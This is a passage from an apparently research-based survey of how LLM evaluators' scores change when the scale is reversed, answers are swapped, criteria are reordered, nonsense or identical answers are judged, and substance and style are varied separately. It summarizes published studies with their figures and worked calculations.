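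Its agreement after reversal would be 20%. Two unrelated sets of scores with this distribution would match more often, on 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.25² = 27.5% of answers. Observed agreement on SummEval was between 65% and 82% for the six evaluators above.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the invented distribution. To reach Gemma's 81% by repeating numbers, an evaluator would have to give 81% of the summaries a 3. The argument is stronger for the ten-point scale used for MT-Bench. No whole number equals 11 minus itself, so an evaluator would never agree with itself if it repeated its numbers after the scale was reversed. Observed agreement was between 50% and 62%.

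System rankings support the same conclusion. If evaluators gave the same numbers after the scale was reversed, the ranking would also reverse, giving a Kendall's tau of −1 between the two scale directions. On SummEval, tau was between 0.82 and 0.96. Rankings were less stable on BiGGen-Bench, where the best system changed with the direction of the scale for two of the seven evaluators, but that benchmark has only four systems.

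So the evaluators mostly followed the reversed scale but made some errors. If all the errors were repeated numbers, each repetition would have an 80% chance of eliminating a match in the invented distribution. Gemma's deficit of 0.169 would then correspond to repeating the number on about 21% of summaries (0.169 / 0.8), and gpt-5.4's to about 5%. But a mild bias toward certain numbers could produce the same deficits by moving borderline answers one level. Exact-match agreement can't distinguish between the two explanations because it treats a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1.

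Even perfect agreement would not show that the evaluators used the criterion, because an evaluator that judged only general quality could follow a reversed scale just as well.

### Which criteria suffered most

On SummEval, six of the seven evaluators had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on factual consistency. On BiGGen-Bench, tasks about what other people know or believe were among the three worst categories for six evaluators. Tasks that require staying close to supplied material had the smallest average deficit, 0.040.

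Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that a criterion is more robust when the evaluator can check the answer against a reference, such as the source article. Coherence has no such reference, so the evaluator has to form its own standard. They also list exceptions. On BiGGen-Bench, safety has fairly explicit criteria but was the second most affected category, while open-ended reasoning was little affected. For gpt-5.4, factual consistency was the worst SummEval criterion, with a deficit of 0.087. Another possibility is that some criteria produce more borderline answers than others. A summary without errors is easy to place at the top of the scale, whichever number marks the top, but a somewhat coherent one could fit either of two levels. Testing either explanation would require rewriting the rubrics while keeping the same answers.

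### Averaging the two directions

If the direction of the scale affects scores, one remedy is to use both directions and average the results. On a 1-to-5 scale, an answer that receives a 4 in the original direction and a 3 in the reversed one gets (4 + (6 − 3)) / 2 = 3.5.

The average correlated better with human ratings than a single original-scale score did in 13 of 14 cases on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench, although most gains were between 0.01 and 0.02. On the three benchmarks with pairs, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. The largest gain was 3.3 percentage points, on RewardBench.

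However, the average uses two scores instead of one, which can help by itself because averaging reduces random error and half points break ties between answers. The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison for the four open models, between averaging one score from each direction and averaging two from the same direction. The mixed average was not clearly better than both same-direction averages in any of the 20 settings.

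With Gemma on RewardBench, for example, the mixture beat two original-scale scores by 2.84 points but two reversed scores by only 0.19. Two reversed scores were therefore 2.65 points better than two original ones, so most of the gain came from including the reversed scale, which happened to work better, rather than from opposite errors canceling out. Averaging still spares the researcher from choosing a direction arbitrarily, but it does not make the evaluator read the descriptions more carefully.

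### Swapping the two answers

The oldest and most common invariance test swaps the positions of two answers. Results vary widely between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The share of verdicts that failed to reverse properly was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

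In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked at where such preferences come from. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, with each summary limited to about a tenth of the article's length. Four evaluators then compared each pair of summaries in both orders. Half of the prompts had the article before the summaries, and half had it after. The table shows how often an evaluator chose the same position both times, and so changed which summary it preferred.

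| Evaluator | Article before: first position twice | Article before: second position twice | Article after: first position twice | Article after: second position twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In these cases, evaluators favored the summary next to the article in seven of the eight settings. Random inconsistency would have split the cases about equally between the two positions. DeepSeek favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after, so a claim that a model "prefers the first answer" may be true of only one layout.

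Zarei and colleagues suggest that evaluators fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. If so, the unstable pairs should be more alike than the stable ones. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, they were only slightly more alike, averaging 0.876 against 0.868. Zarei and colleagues reply that nearly all their pairs were similar, so evaluators could have fallen back on position in any of them. That is possible, but similarity in meaning is also a poor measure of difference in quality. Two summaries that differ only in one date would score as very similar, even if one is accurate and the other is not.

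Studies report both the flip rate, or share of pairs with a changed preference, and position bias, which is how far the share of first-position choices departs from one half. When every comparison has a winner,

position bias = |F − S| / 2

where F is the share of pairs on which the evaluator chose the first position twice and S the share on which it chose the second position twice. For DeepSeek with the article before the summaries, this is (0.523 − 0.010) / 2 = 0.256. For GPT-OSS-120b with the article after them, it is only 0.005, although the preferred summary changed on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Position bias near zero can therefore hide many unstable verdicts, because opposite flips cancel out.

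Norman and colleagues measured position bias and repeat agreement across a wider set of models. On MT-Bench, the position bias of their 21 evaluators ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If we ignore ties, 0.192 means the preferred answer changed on at least 38% of pairs when the order was swapped. Yet Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement in the study, at 0.992. An evaluator that strongly favors one position repeats its verdicts very reliably, so high repeat agreement can't replace a test that swaps the answers.

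Evaluators usually had higher flip rates on harder questions. Among the 16 evaluators tested, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, with flip rates about 40% lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Low position bias on one task doesn't carry over to another. Norman and colleagues reported a position bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval and found 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever response came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first.

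### Allowing the evaluator to call a tie

Zarei and colleagues found that letting the evaluator answer "equal" often increased disagreement between the two orders when used on its own, although it should help if position decides close cases. They counted a disagreement if the preferred summary changed or if the evaluator answered "equal" in only one order. By this measure, disagreement rose in six of eight settings. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek's rose from 53% to 70%. DeepSeek chose "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, so the presence of the option changed its other choices.

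Results were better when the evaluator wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion before comparing them and could answer "equal". Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when it judged each criterion without either measure. For GPT-4o-mini with the article after the summaries, disagreement fell from 82% to 36%.

Much of this consistency came from ties. With both measures in place, the evaluators answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. An evaluator that always answered "equal" would have a disagreement rate of zero. The ties may be correct, since the summaries were similar and of equal length, but there were no human judgments to check them against. Zarei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often an evaluator chooses a consistent winner alongside its rate of disagreement.

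### Verdicts that survive a swap

An evaluator can give the same verdict in both orders and still be relying on a surface cue. If it always chooses the longer answer, for example, it will choose the polished bridge summary, which is longer, whether that summary appears as A or B. It then passes the order test but gets factual consistency wrong both times. Swapping the order can expose only cues tied to position, because length, formatting, tone and grammar move with the answer.

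Zarei and colleagues' data contain a preference for longer summaries that swapping the order would not have revealed. Before they enforced the length limit, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. Enforcing it reduced the average difference between winner and loser from about 13 words to about one, and the longer summary then won 57%. The original preference was not necessarily a mistake, because a longer summary can include more of the important facts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations of about 0.01 or less for all 21 evaluators, but they warn against applying that result to other prompts and tasks.

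*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four evaluators on pairs of answers from JudgeBench. When swapping the answers changed an evaluator's preference, its original verdict had been right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When the preference held, the verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time. Swapping therefore helps identify verdicts that shouldn't be trusted, but 31% to 40% of the verdicts that held were still wrong. Some of these errors may come from surface cues, and others may occur because the evaluator judged the content but got a hard problem wrong.

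### The order of the score levels

Position can matter even when an evaluator scores a single answer, because choosing a score from a list of described levels resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators favor levels at particular places in the list. Each level kept its number and description wherever it appeared.

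Xu and colleagues listed the score levels in ten orders: 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on, then the same rotations backwards. Each level appears twice in each position, so an evaluator that ignores the order will choose each position 20% of the time overall, whatever scores the answers deserve. If the list always ended in 5, as it usually does, an evaluator might choose the last position often just because many answers deserved a 5.

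| Evaluator (SummEval) | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The preference differed by model. Telling evaluators to ignore the order weakened the preference by only 1%. Writing the levels as running text instead of a list strengthened it by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, weakened it by about a third.

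Xu and colleagues also compared scores averaged over the ten orders with scores from ten runs of the usual order. For each prompt, they ranked four answers by each set of scores. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the evaluator and dataset. Position preference may not be the main cause, since GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top-ranked answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Four answers scored on a five-point scale will often tie, and averaging over different orders breaks ties that remain after ten nearly identical runs.

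Averaging over a few orders gives most of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that averaging over ten does. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Running the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared score lists running from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1 and in random order. It also replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. These changes moved GPT-4o's correlations with the reference scores by only about 0.03. On BiGGen-Bench, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.569 to 0.585 when the list started with 5. Smaller models' correlations changed more. On Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chatbot prompts, Qwen3-8B's correlation with scores from GPT-4.1 fell from 0.664 to 0.550 with the descending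 list and to 0.514 with a random one.

Individual scores can change even when the correlations stay similar, as in the tests that removed the rubric. Li and colleagues recommend trying a descending list because it improved most results for three of their five evaluators. This change would not improve the results of an evaluator that depended only on the descriptions.

### Scoring several criteria together

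Many prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once to save time and money, and the order of the criteria may also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria for SummEval and for HANNA, a set of stories scored on six criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its position in the list. Qwen3.5-9B gave stories an engagement score 0.52 points above its average when engagement came first and 0.25 below it when engagement came fourth. Moving a criterion changed its score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, enough to change the ranking of two similar answers.

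The way a scoring method processes the rubric may affect how sensitive it is to the order of the criteria. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) reversed that order for several methods based on GPT-4o-mini. Agreement with human scores shifted more for methods that gave the model the original rubric directly than for their own method, which first converts the rubric into a fixed checklist. Their method also adjusts its scores to match a sample of human ones, which may explain some of its stability.

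*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether an evaluator's verdict on one criterion changes when other criteria are in the same prompt. Its evaluators judged each criterion in a separate prompt and then judged up to ten together. On HealthBench, 88.7% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts on single criteria stayed the same. The model gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of the conversations, but one changed verdict is enough to spoil a match. If changes were independent, ten criteria would all match in 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 30% of cases.

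Ordinary inconsistency can't explain the result either. The evaluators gave the same answer at least 98% of the time when a prompt was repeated. If that figure applies to each criterion separately, all ten would match in about 82% of conversations.

The interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 when it judged eight. When the researchers added unrelated criteria from other conversations, the model kept all its original scores on only 20% of the samples.

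The paper's remedy is to train a model to analyze each criterion in a joint prompt much as it would analyze that criterion alone. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, the share of samples with fully matching scores rose from 22% to 59%. But separate verdicts are not always better. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of criteria when judging them separately and 77.3% when judging them together, perhaps because related criteria supplied useful context. After training, its joint verdicts were more consistent with its separate ones but agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 73.1% of criteria.

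## Nonsense answers and identical answers

In a null test, the researcher gives the evaluator either a meaningless answer or two identical answers. Any credit for the meaningless answer, or any preference between the identical ones, must come from something other than content. This differs from swapping two answers or reversing a scale, which changes the layout but keeps the content.

This reasoning works only if the criterion requires something that nonsense lacks. A blank summary of the bridge article contains nothing that conflicts with the article, so on a literal reading of the factual consistency scale it deserves a 5. Completeness would be a better criterion, because a blank or meaningless summary clearly fails it. The criterion matters less when the answers are identical, but the evaluator must have the option of declaring a tie. If it has to reply A or B, it will pick a winner no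 matter how carefully it reads the answers.

### Nonsense essays before LLM evaluators

Testing companies scored essays by computer long before large language models existed. *BABEL Generator* describes a program that Perelman and three colleagues built to test these systems. From a few keywords, it produces grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman reasoned that if a scoring system consistently gave such text high marks, it was not measuring anything essential to communication.

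The team submitted BABEL essays to a practice website for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, where a program called e-rater scored them on a scale up to 6. Of the 38 essays that Perelman lists with scores, 16 received a 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4. The essays that received a 4 were also the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while every essay that received a 6 had at least 896. E-rater may have given higher scores to essays because they were longer, but the team did not vary length separately from other features.

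Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, confirmed the problem with 106,239 BABEL essays. Cahill and Flor worked for Educational Testing Service, which developed e-rater. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5. It calculated each score as a weighted sum of features such as grammatical errors, sentence variety and vocabulary, and BABEL essays do well on many of these. Their vocabulary was so unusual that its sophistication scores did not overlap with those of student essays, but a weighted sum includes no check for implausible values. A 2016 version that also measured coherence gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still far too high.

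Cahill and colleagues then trained a separate program to detect BABEL essays. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly and flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. (The abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five exam tasks.) In a reply, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman objected that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, since BABEL was a research tool. The objection is fair, because filtering out one program's nonsense doesn't change the scoring method.

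Nonsense can also earn credit for reasons other than impressive vocabulary. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two neural networks trained to score essays gave credit to the same BABEL essay. One gave it 22 points out of 30 and the other gave it 18. In the network that gave 18, rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score and common ones such as "celebration" raised it. A null test can show that a scorer gives undeserved credit, but finding out why takes further experiments.

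### What newer scorers do with nonsense

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests a system that scores short answers about situations such as a dispute between two students leading a project. GPT-5 models check each answer for behavior relevant to a skill, such as collaboration, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the assessment, altered 545 student answers in several ways.

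| Version of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| Random edits to 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random edits to 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| Moved to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Moved to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

At 30%, a determined reader can still make out many of the words, so a nearly unchanged score is reasonable. At 50%, the text is close to random letters, and the average score of 1.70 is a large drop but still 0.70 above the minimum. The regression may contribute to that 0.70, because it does not necessarily return exactly 1 when the models find none of the relevant behavior.

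Walsh and Ivan conclude that the system penalizes off-topic answers appropriately. But answers moved to another question about the same skill kept about 65% of their points above the minimum ((2.38 − 1) / (3.11 − 1)). Whether this is too generous depends on the criterion, because an answer to the wrong question can show that a student knows how to collaborate without addressing the situation described.

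The same study also added text without new content. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score to 2.82, and restating the scenario left it at 3.12. But Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that duplicated text inflated the scores given by an older type of language model, a DeBERTa-based scorer they had trained on scored essays. Walsh and Ivan put the average increase at 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

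Recent models have done worse with ornate nonsense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain and wrote increasingly strange versions, adding technical jargon, references to the body and the atmosphere of crime films. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher for literary quality, even with reasoning on. One highly rated passage began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

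Literary quality is hard to use as a criterion in a null test, because experimental writing can be obscure and still have merit. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher quoted in the article, doubted that people are very different, and the article mentions no human ratings that could settle the question. After Heilig published an earlier version of the experiment, he noticed that GPT had begun calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". A model may recognize test items once they are public, so good results on old items are weak evidence of how it will judge new nonsense.

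The type of nonsense probably matters too. Random letters have no grammar, vocabulary or meaning, so an evaluator can reject them on appearance alone. Heilig's passages and the BABEL essays keep some features of skilled writing, so they are a stricter test of whether the evaluator needs content.

### Meaningless passages that contain the query

Researchers who build search engines need labels for how well each passage answers a query, and they increasingly get them from LLM evaluators. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, gave nine models passages of 100 randomly chosen words. The researchers inserted the query either whole, at a random point, or as separate words. The models rated the passages from 0 ("irrelevant") to 3 ("perfectly relevant"), and the correct label was always 0.

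GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages (about 14 of 53, one per query) perfectly relevant when the prompt was basic and the whole query was inserted. It made fewer errors when the query's words were scattered, and when the prompt asked for an explanation or broke the task into steps. GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, mostly avoided rating the random passages as relevant.

Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into real passages that both the human assessors and the model had judged irrelevant. More of these passages received a label above 0, but the label was usually 1, defined as "seems related to the query but does not answer it". That arguably fits a passage that contains the query, so labels of 2 and 3 are clearer errors.

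On unaltered passages, GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other in earlier studies. Across all 27 combinations of model and prompt, higher agreement with human labels (kappa) went with lower average error on the altered passages (correlation −0.68), but it accounted for less than half of the variation in that error (0.68² = 0.46). Relevant passages in an ordinary collection tend to contain the query's words, so an evaluator that relies partly on matching words will often be right.

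*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) continues this research with rewritten and artificial passages that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The bias it reports is therefore hard to explain by memorization alone, though the study used only one prompt and mostly short passages. Researchers have also built outputs that score well with LLM evaluators despite being the same for every question.

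### Two identical answers

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) measures an evaluator's preference between two identical answers. It calls this preference dark current, after the signal that remains in a light sensor when no light reaches it. The tests used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as better than others. In the null test, the evaluator compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself. In the matched test, it compared the same answer with a worse one of similar length, in both orders.

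With the neutral prompt, evaluators were told to pick the response that better answered the request, and could declare a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. With the strict prompt, they could pick a response only if it had a "material quality advantage", and were told to declare a tie when the evidence was insufficient. Usami and colleagues first tested two Qwen models and later repeated the comparisons with two more evaluators.

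| Evaluator | Prompt | Preferences between copies (of 102) | Better answer chosen (of 204) | Ties | Worse answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 168 (82.4%) | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 120 (58.8%) | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 178 (87.3%) | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 162 (79.4%) | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 185 (90.7%) | 1 | 18 |
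| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 183 (89.7%) | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 182 (89.2%) | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 177 (86.8%) | 15 | 12 |

One reply from Qwen2.5-32B under the strict prompt was invalid and counts as a failure. Usami and colleagues report no verdicts for another evaluator, Devstral Small 2, because 211 of its 612 replies broke the required output format.

Qwen2.5-32B had a perfect result on the null test of identical answers under both prompts, but under the strict prompt it found the better answer in only 58.8% of comparisons. A useless evaluator that called every comparison a tie would also have a perfect null result, and an evaluator can recognize identical texts without judging their quality. The null test therefore needs a matched test in which the answers differ, with the same evaluator, prompt and questions.

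The matched test also showed a position effect, which the test with copies had not. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 46.1% of comparisons in one order and 71.6% in the other.

A model can score low under the strict prompt without reading poorly, because the prompt encouraged ties and the benchmark counted every tie as a failure. Nobody checked whether the better answers had a material advantage. When Qwen2.5-32B picked an answer, it was right slightly more often under the strict prompt (120 of 136 choices, or 88%) than under the neutral one (168 of 203, or 83%).

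Usami and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each type of error by how serious it is. If a wrong choice has a penalty of 1 and a tie has a penalty of t, the total penalty for Qwen2.5-32B is 35 + t with the neutral prompt and 16 + 67t with the strict one, leaving out the invalid reply. The strict prompt is better only if t is below 19/66, or about 0.29. It might suit someone who can send ties to a human expert, but not someone who needs a winner each time. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt produced more ties and more wrong choices, so it was worse for any positive t.

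An evaluator that preferred one copy 2.9% of the time would still show no preference in 102 independent trials about 5% of the time (0.971¹⁰² ≈ 0.05), so zero preferences in 102 trials gives a 95% upper limit of 2.9%. Usami and colleagues required an upper limit of at most 5%. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b showed two preferences in 102 trials. Its upper limit was therefore 6.0%, and it did not meet the requirement, although it chose well between different answers.

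A larger test showed that an evaluator can do well overall but poorly on one type of question. On 485 further questions, Qwen3.5-35B never preferred one of two identical answers to the other, and under the strict prompt it chose the better answer in 79.7% of comparisons. On questions that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, it did so in only 37.7%. Ties count as failures, so it may not have chosen the worse answer in most of these comparisons.

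### Where false preferences come from

Exact copies are an easy null test because the evaluator can detect that they match. Usami and colleagues ran a harder test with 60 pairs of differently worded answers. They listed five required elements for each of ten tasks, and both answers in a pair covered the same elements. The two answers differed in length by at most five words, and each evaluator judged every pair in both orders.

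If a tie is the correct verdict, a false preference can take three forms:

- **Stable content preference:** the same answer wins in both orders.
- **Position preference:** the same position wins in both orders, so the winning answer changes.
- **One-sided choice:** the evaluator chooses an answer in one order and calls a tie in the other.

The overall rate counts individual comparisons, so a one-sided choice contributes only half as much as the other two:

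false-preference rate = stable share + position share + ½ × one-sided share

| Evaluator | Stable content | Position | One-sided | Tie in both orders | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B never called a tie, so its false-preference rate is 100%. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it chose the same position both times, and in the other two it chose the same answer. Counting only verdicts that favor the same answer in both orders would remove those 58 and leave two false preferences. For Qwen2.5-14B, which had almost the same overall rate, the same rule would leave 27.

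Qwen2.5-14B may have picked the same answer twice in those 27 pairs by chance. An evaluator that chose positions at random would pick the same answer twice in about half the pairs and the same position twice in the rest, which is close to Qwen2.5-14B's split of 27 to 32. Slightly rewording the prompt would help show whether the preferences are stable, since an arbitrary choice would often change.

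A model with false preferences can also judge real differences well. When one answer covered a single extra element, Qwen2.5-14B chose it every time, Qwen2.5-32B in 94% of comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B in 61%. The strict prompt eliminated Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences on the equivalent pairs, but it also reduced how often the model chose the answer with the extra element, from 94% to 50%.

Two answers that cover the same elements may still differ in clarity, so a preference between them is not always a mistake. Usami and colleagues avoided this problem by using 96 small programming tasks. For each task, they wrote two different correct programs and one faulty program, and checked them on every permitted input. Three evaluators (Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron) rated the two correct programs as tied in every comparison. Qwen3.8 chose a correct program over the faulty one at least 95%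 of the time, and gpt-oss-120b always did. So an evaluator can pass both tests, at least on simple programs and when told to ignore style, length and efficiency.

An evaluator can get worse at recognizing ties while getting better at rejecting faulty programs. On 32 of these tasks, Usami and colleagues also showed a third program that could not win. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.8 then correctly called ties 86% of the time, down from 100%, and rejected faulty programs 98% of the time, up from 92%.

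### Why blank answers need a separate count

Llama-3.1-8B also compared identical answers in 120 trials. In 40 of them both answers contained ordinary text, in 40 both were empty, and in 40 both contained only spaces or similar characters. The model called a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text and chose a winner in all of the other 80.

Combining these results gives a false-preference rate of 80/120, or 67%, which an earlier version of the paper reported. That figure describes neither case, and it depends on how many blank pairs the researcher includes. With 40 blank pairs instead of 80, it would have been 50%. The 80 blank trials also used only two prompts, repeated 40 times each, so they don't show how often Llama would fail on other prompts.

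Blank answers can occur in practice when a system crashes or returns nothing. Llama's choices between blanks have an effect only if the software doesn't reject blank answers before they reach the evaluator. In that case, an evaluator that always ties on identical non-blank text can still declare a winner between two systems that both failed to answer.

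## Changing an answer's substance or its style, one at a time

Another kind of test keeps the criterion fixed and varies an answer's substance and style separately, so the researcher can compare how much each one changes the score. The criterion reversals in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* left each answer unchanged, and a test with two identical answers varies neither substance nor style.

### The two-by-two design

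The two bridge summaries differ in both substance and style, since one is polished and wrong and the other is clumsy and right. The design also needs a polished, correct version and a clumsy, wrong one.

| Style | Right details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Crews will begin work in March and expect to finish within six weeks. | The city council voted on Monday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Crews will begin work in May and expect to finish within eight weeks. |
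| Clumsy | Council vote Tuesday for close Mill Street bridge, need repair. Work begin March, take six week. | Council vote Monday for close Mill Street bridge, need repair. Work begin May, take eight week. |

Call the four scores RP, WP, RC and WC, where R or W stands for right or wrong details and P or C for polished or clumsy style. Then

substance effect = ½ [(RP − WP) + (RC − WC)]

style effect = ½ [(RP − RC) + (WP − WC)]

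interaction = (RP − WP) − (RC − WC)

Each effect averages two comparisons in which only one thing changes. The interaction is the penalty for wrong details in polished text minus the penalty for the same details in clumsy text. The table applies the formulas to three invented evaluators that score factual consistency from 1 to 5.

| Evaluator | RP | WP | RC | WC | Substance | Style | Interaction |
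|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the criterion | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a general impression | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Checks details only if the text is polished | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

If we left out the interaction, the last evaluator would seem to give substance and style equal weight everywhere. An interaction can also come from the scale itself. If clumsy text already gets the lowest score, 1, wrong details can't lower that score further.

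The original pair of summaries cannot separate these effects. The difference WP − RC always equals the style effect minus the substance effect, so it shows only which is larger. The other diagonal, RP − WC, equals their sum, so an evaluator can get that comparison right by responding to either style or substance.

If the criterion is fluency, the style effect should be large and the substance effect should be zero. Scoring the same four texts on both criteria therefore also tests whether the evaluator responds to the criterion.

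*RM-Bench* (2024) uses a similar design to test how reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, compare answers. It includes each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. A comparison is "easy" when the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the wrong answer is more elaborate. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

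### Edits aimed at a single criterion

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to lower a text's quality on one criterion and on any broader criterion that includes it. They applied every edit to 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and had evaluators score the results on 11 criteria.

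Hu and colleagues recruited 40 annotators to check which criteria each edit should affect, and four of them judged each item in a sample. When the annotators had detailed definitions of the criteria, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale after four of the edits.

| Edit | Criterion it targets | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
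|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Use wrong verb forms | Grammaticality | 2.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Put sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The evaluator had instructions to ignore content and meaning when scoring grammaticality, but contradicting the source still lowered that score by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as it lowered the score for the criterion the edit targeted. Other edits barely changed even the scores they should have lowered. Putting sentences in the wrong order lowered coherence by 0.15 points, and deleting a sentence lowered informativeness by 0.11.

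The criterion still had some influence, because spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality scores most and contradictions lowered non-contradiction scores most. But much of the drop also appeared when the criterion was left empty, so Hu and colleagues suspected that evaluators have a default way of judging that persists regardless of the prompt. Telling the evaluator to consider only the stated criterion improved results slightly and inconsistently.

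Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the data. It was more reliable than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should have dropped, but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Each edited text had only one kind of flaw, so the experiment can't measure how substance and style interact.

### Newer evaluators

Nobody appears to have repeated these 18 edits with evaluators from 2025 or 2026, but later studies have found similar confusion between criteria. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), weakening a scientific paper's soundness left its soundness score about the same but lowered its presentation score. Edits to presentation did not affect other scores.

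*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also reports that LLM judges give similar scores across criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them, and suggests judging each criterion independently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, using a separate call for each essay criterion halved the halo effect. Separate calls are unlikely to eliminate the effect, though, because Hu and colleagues' prompts already asked about one criterion at a time.

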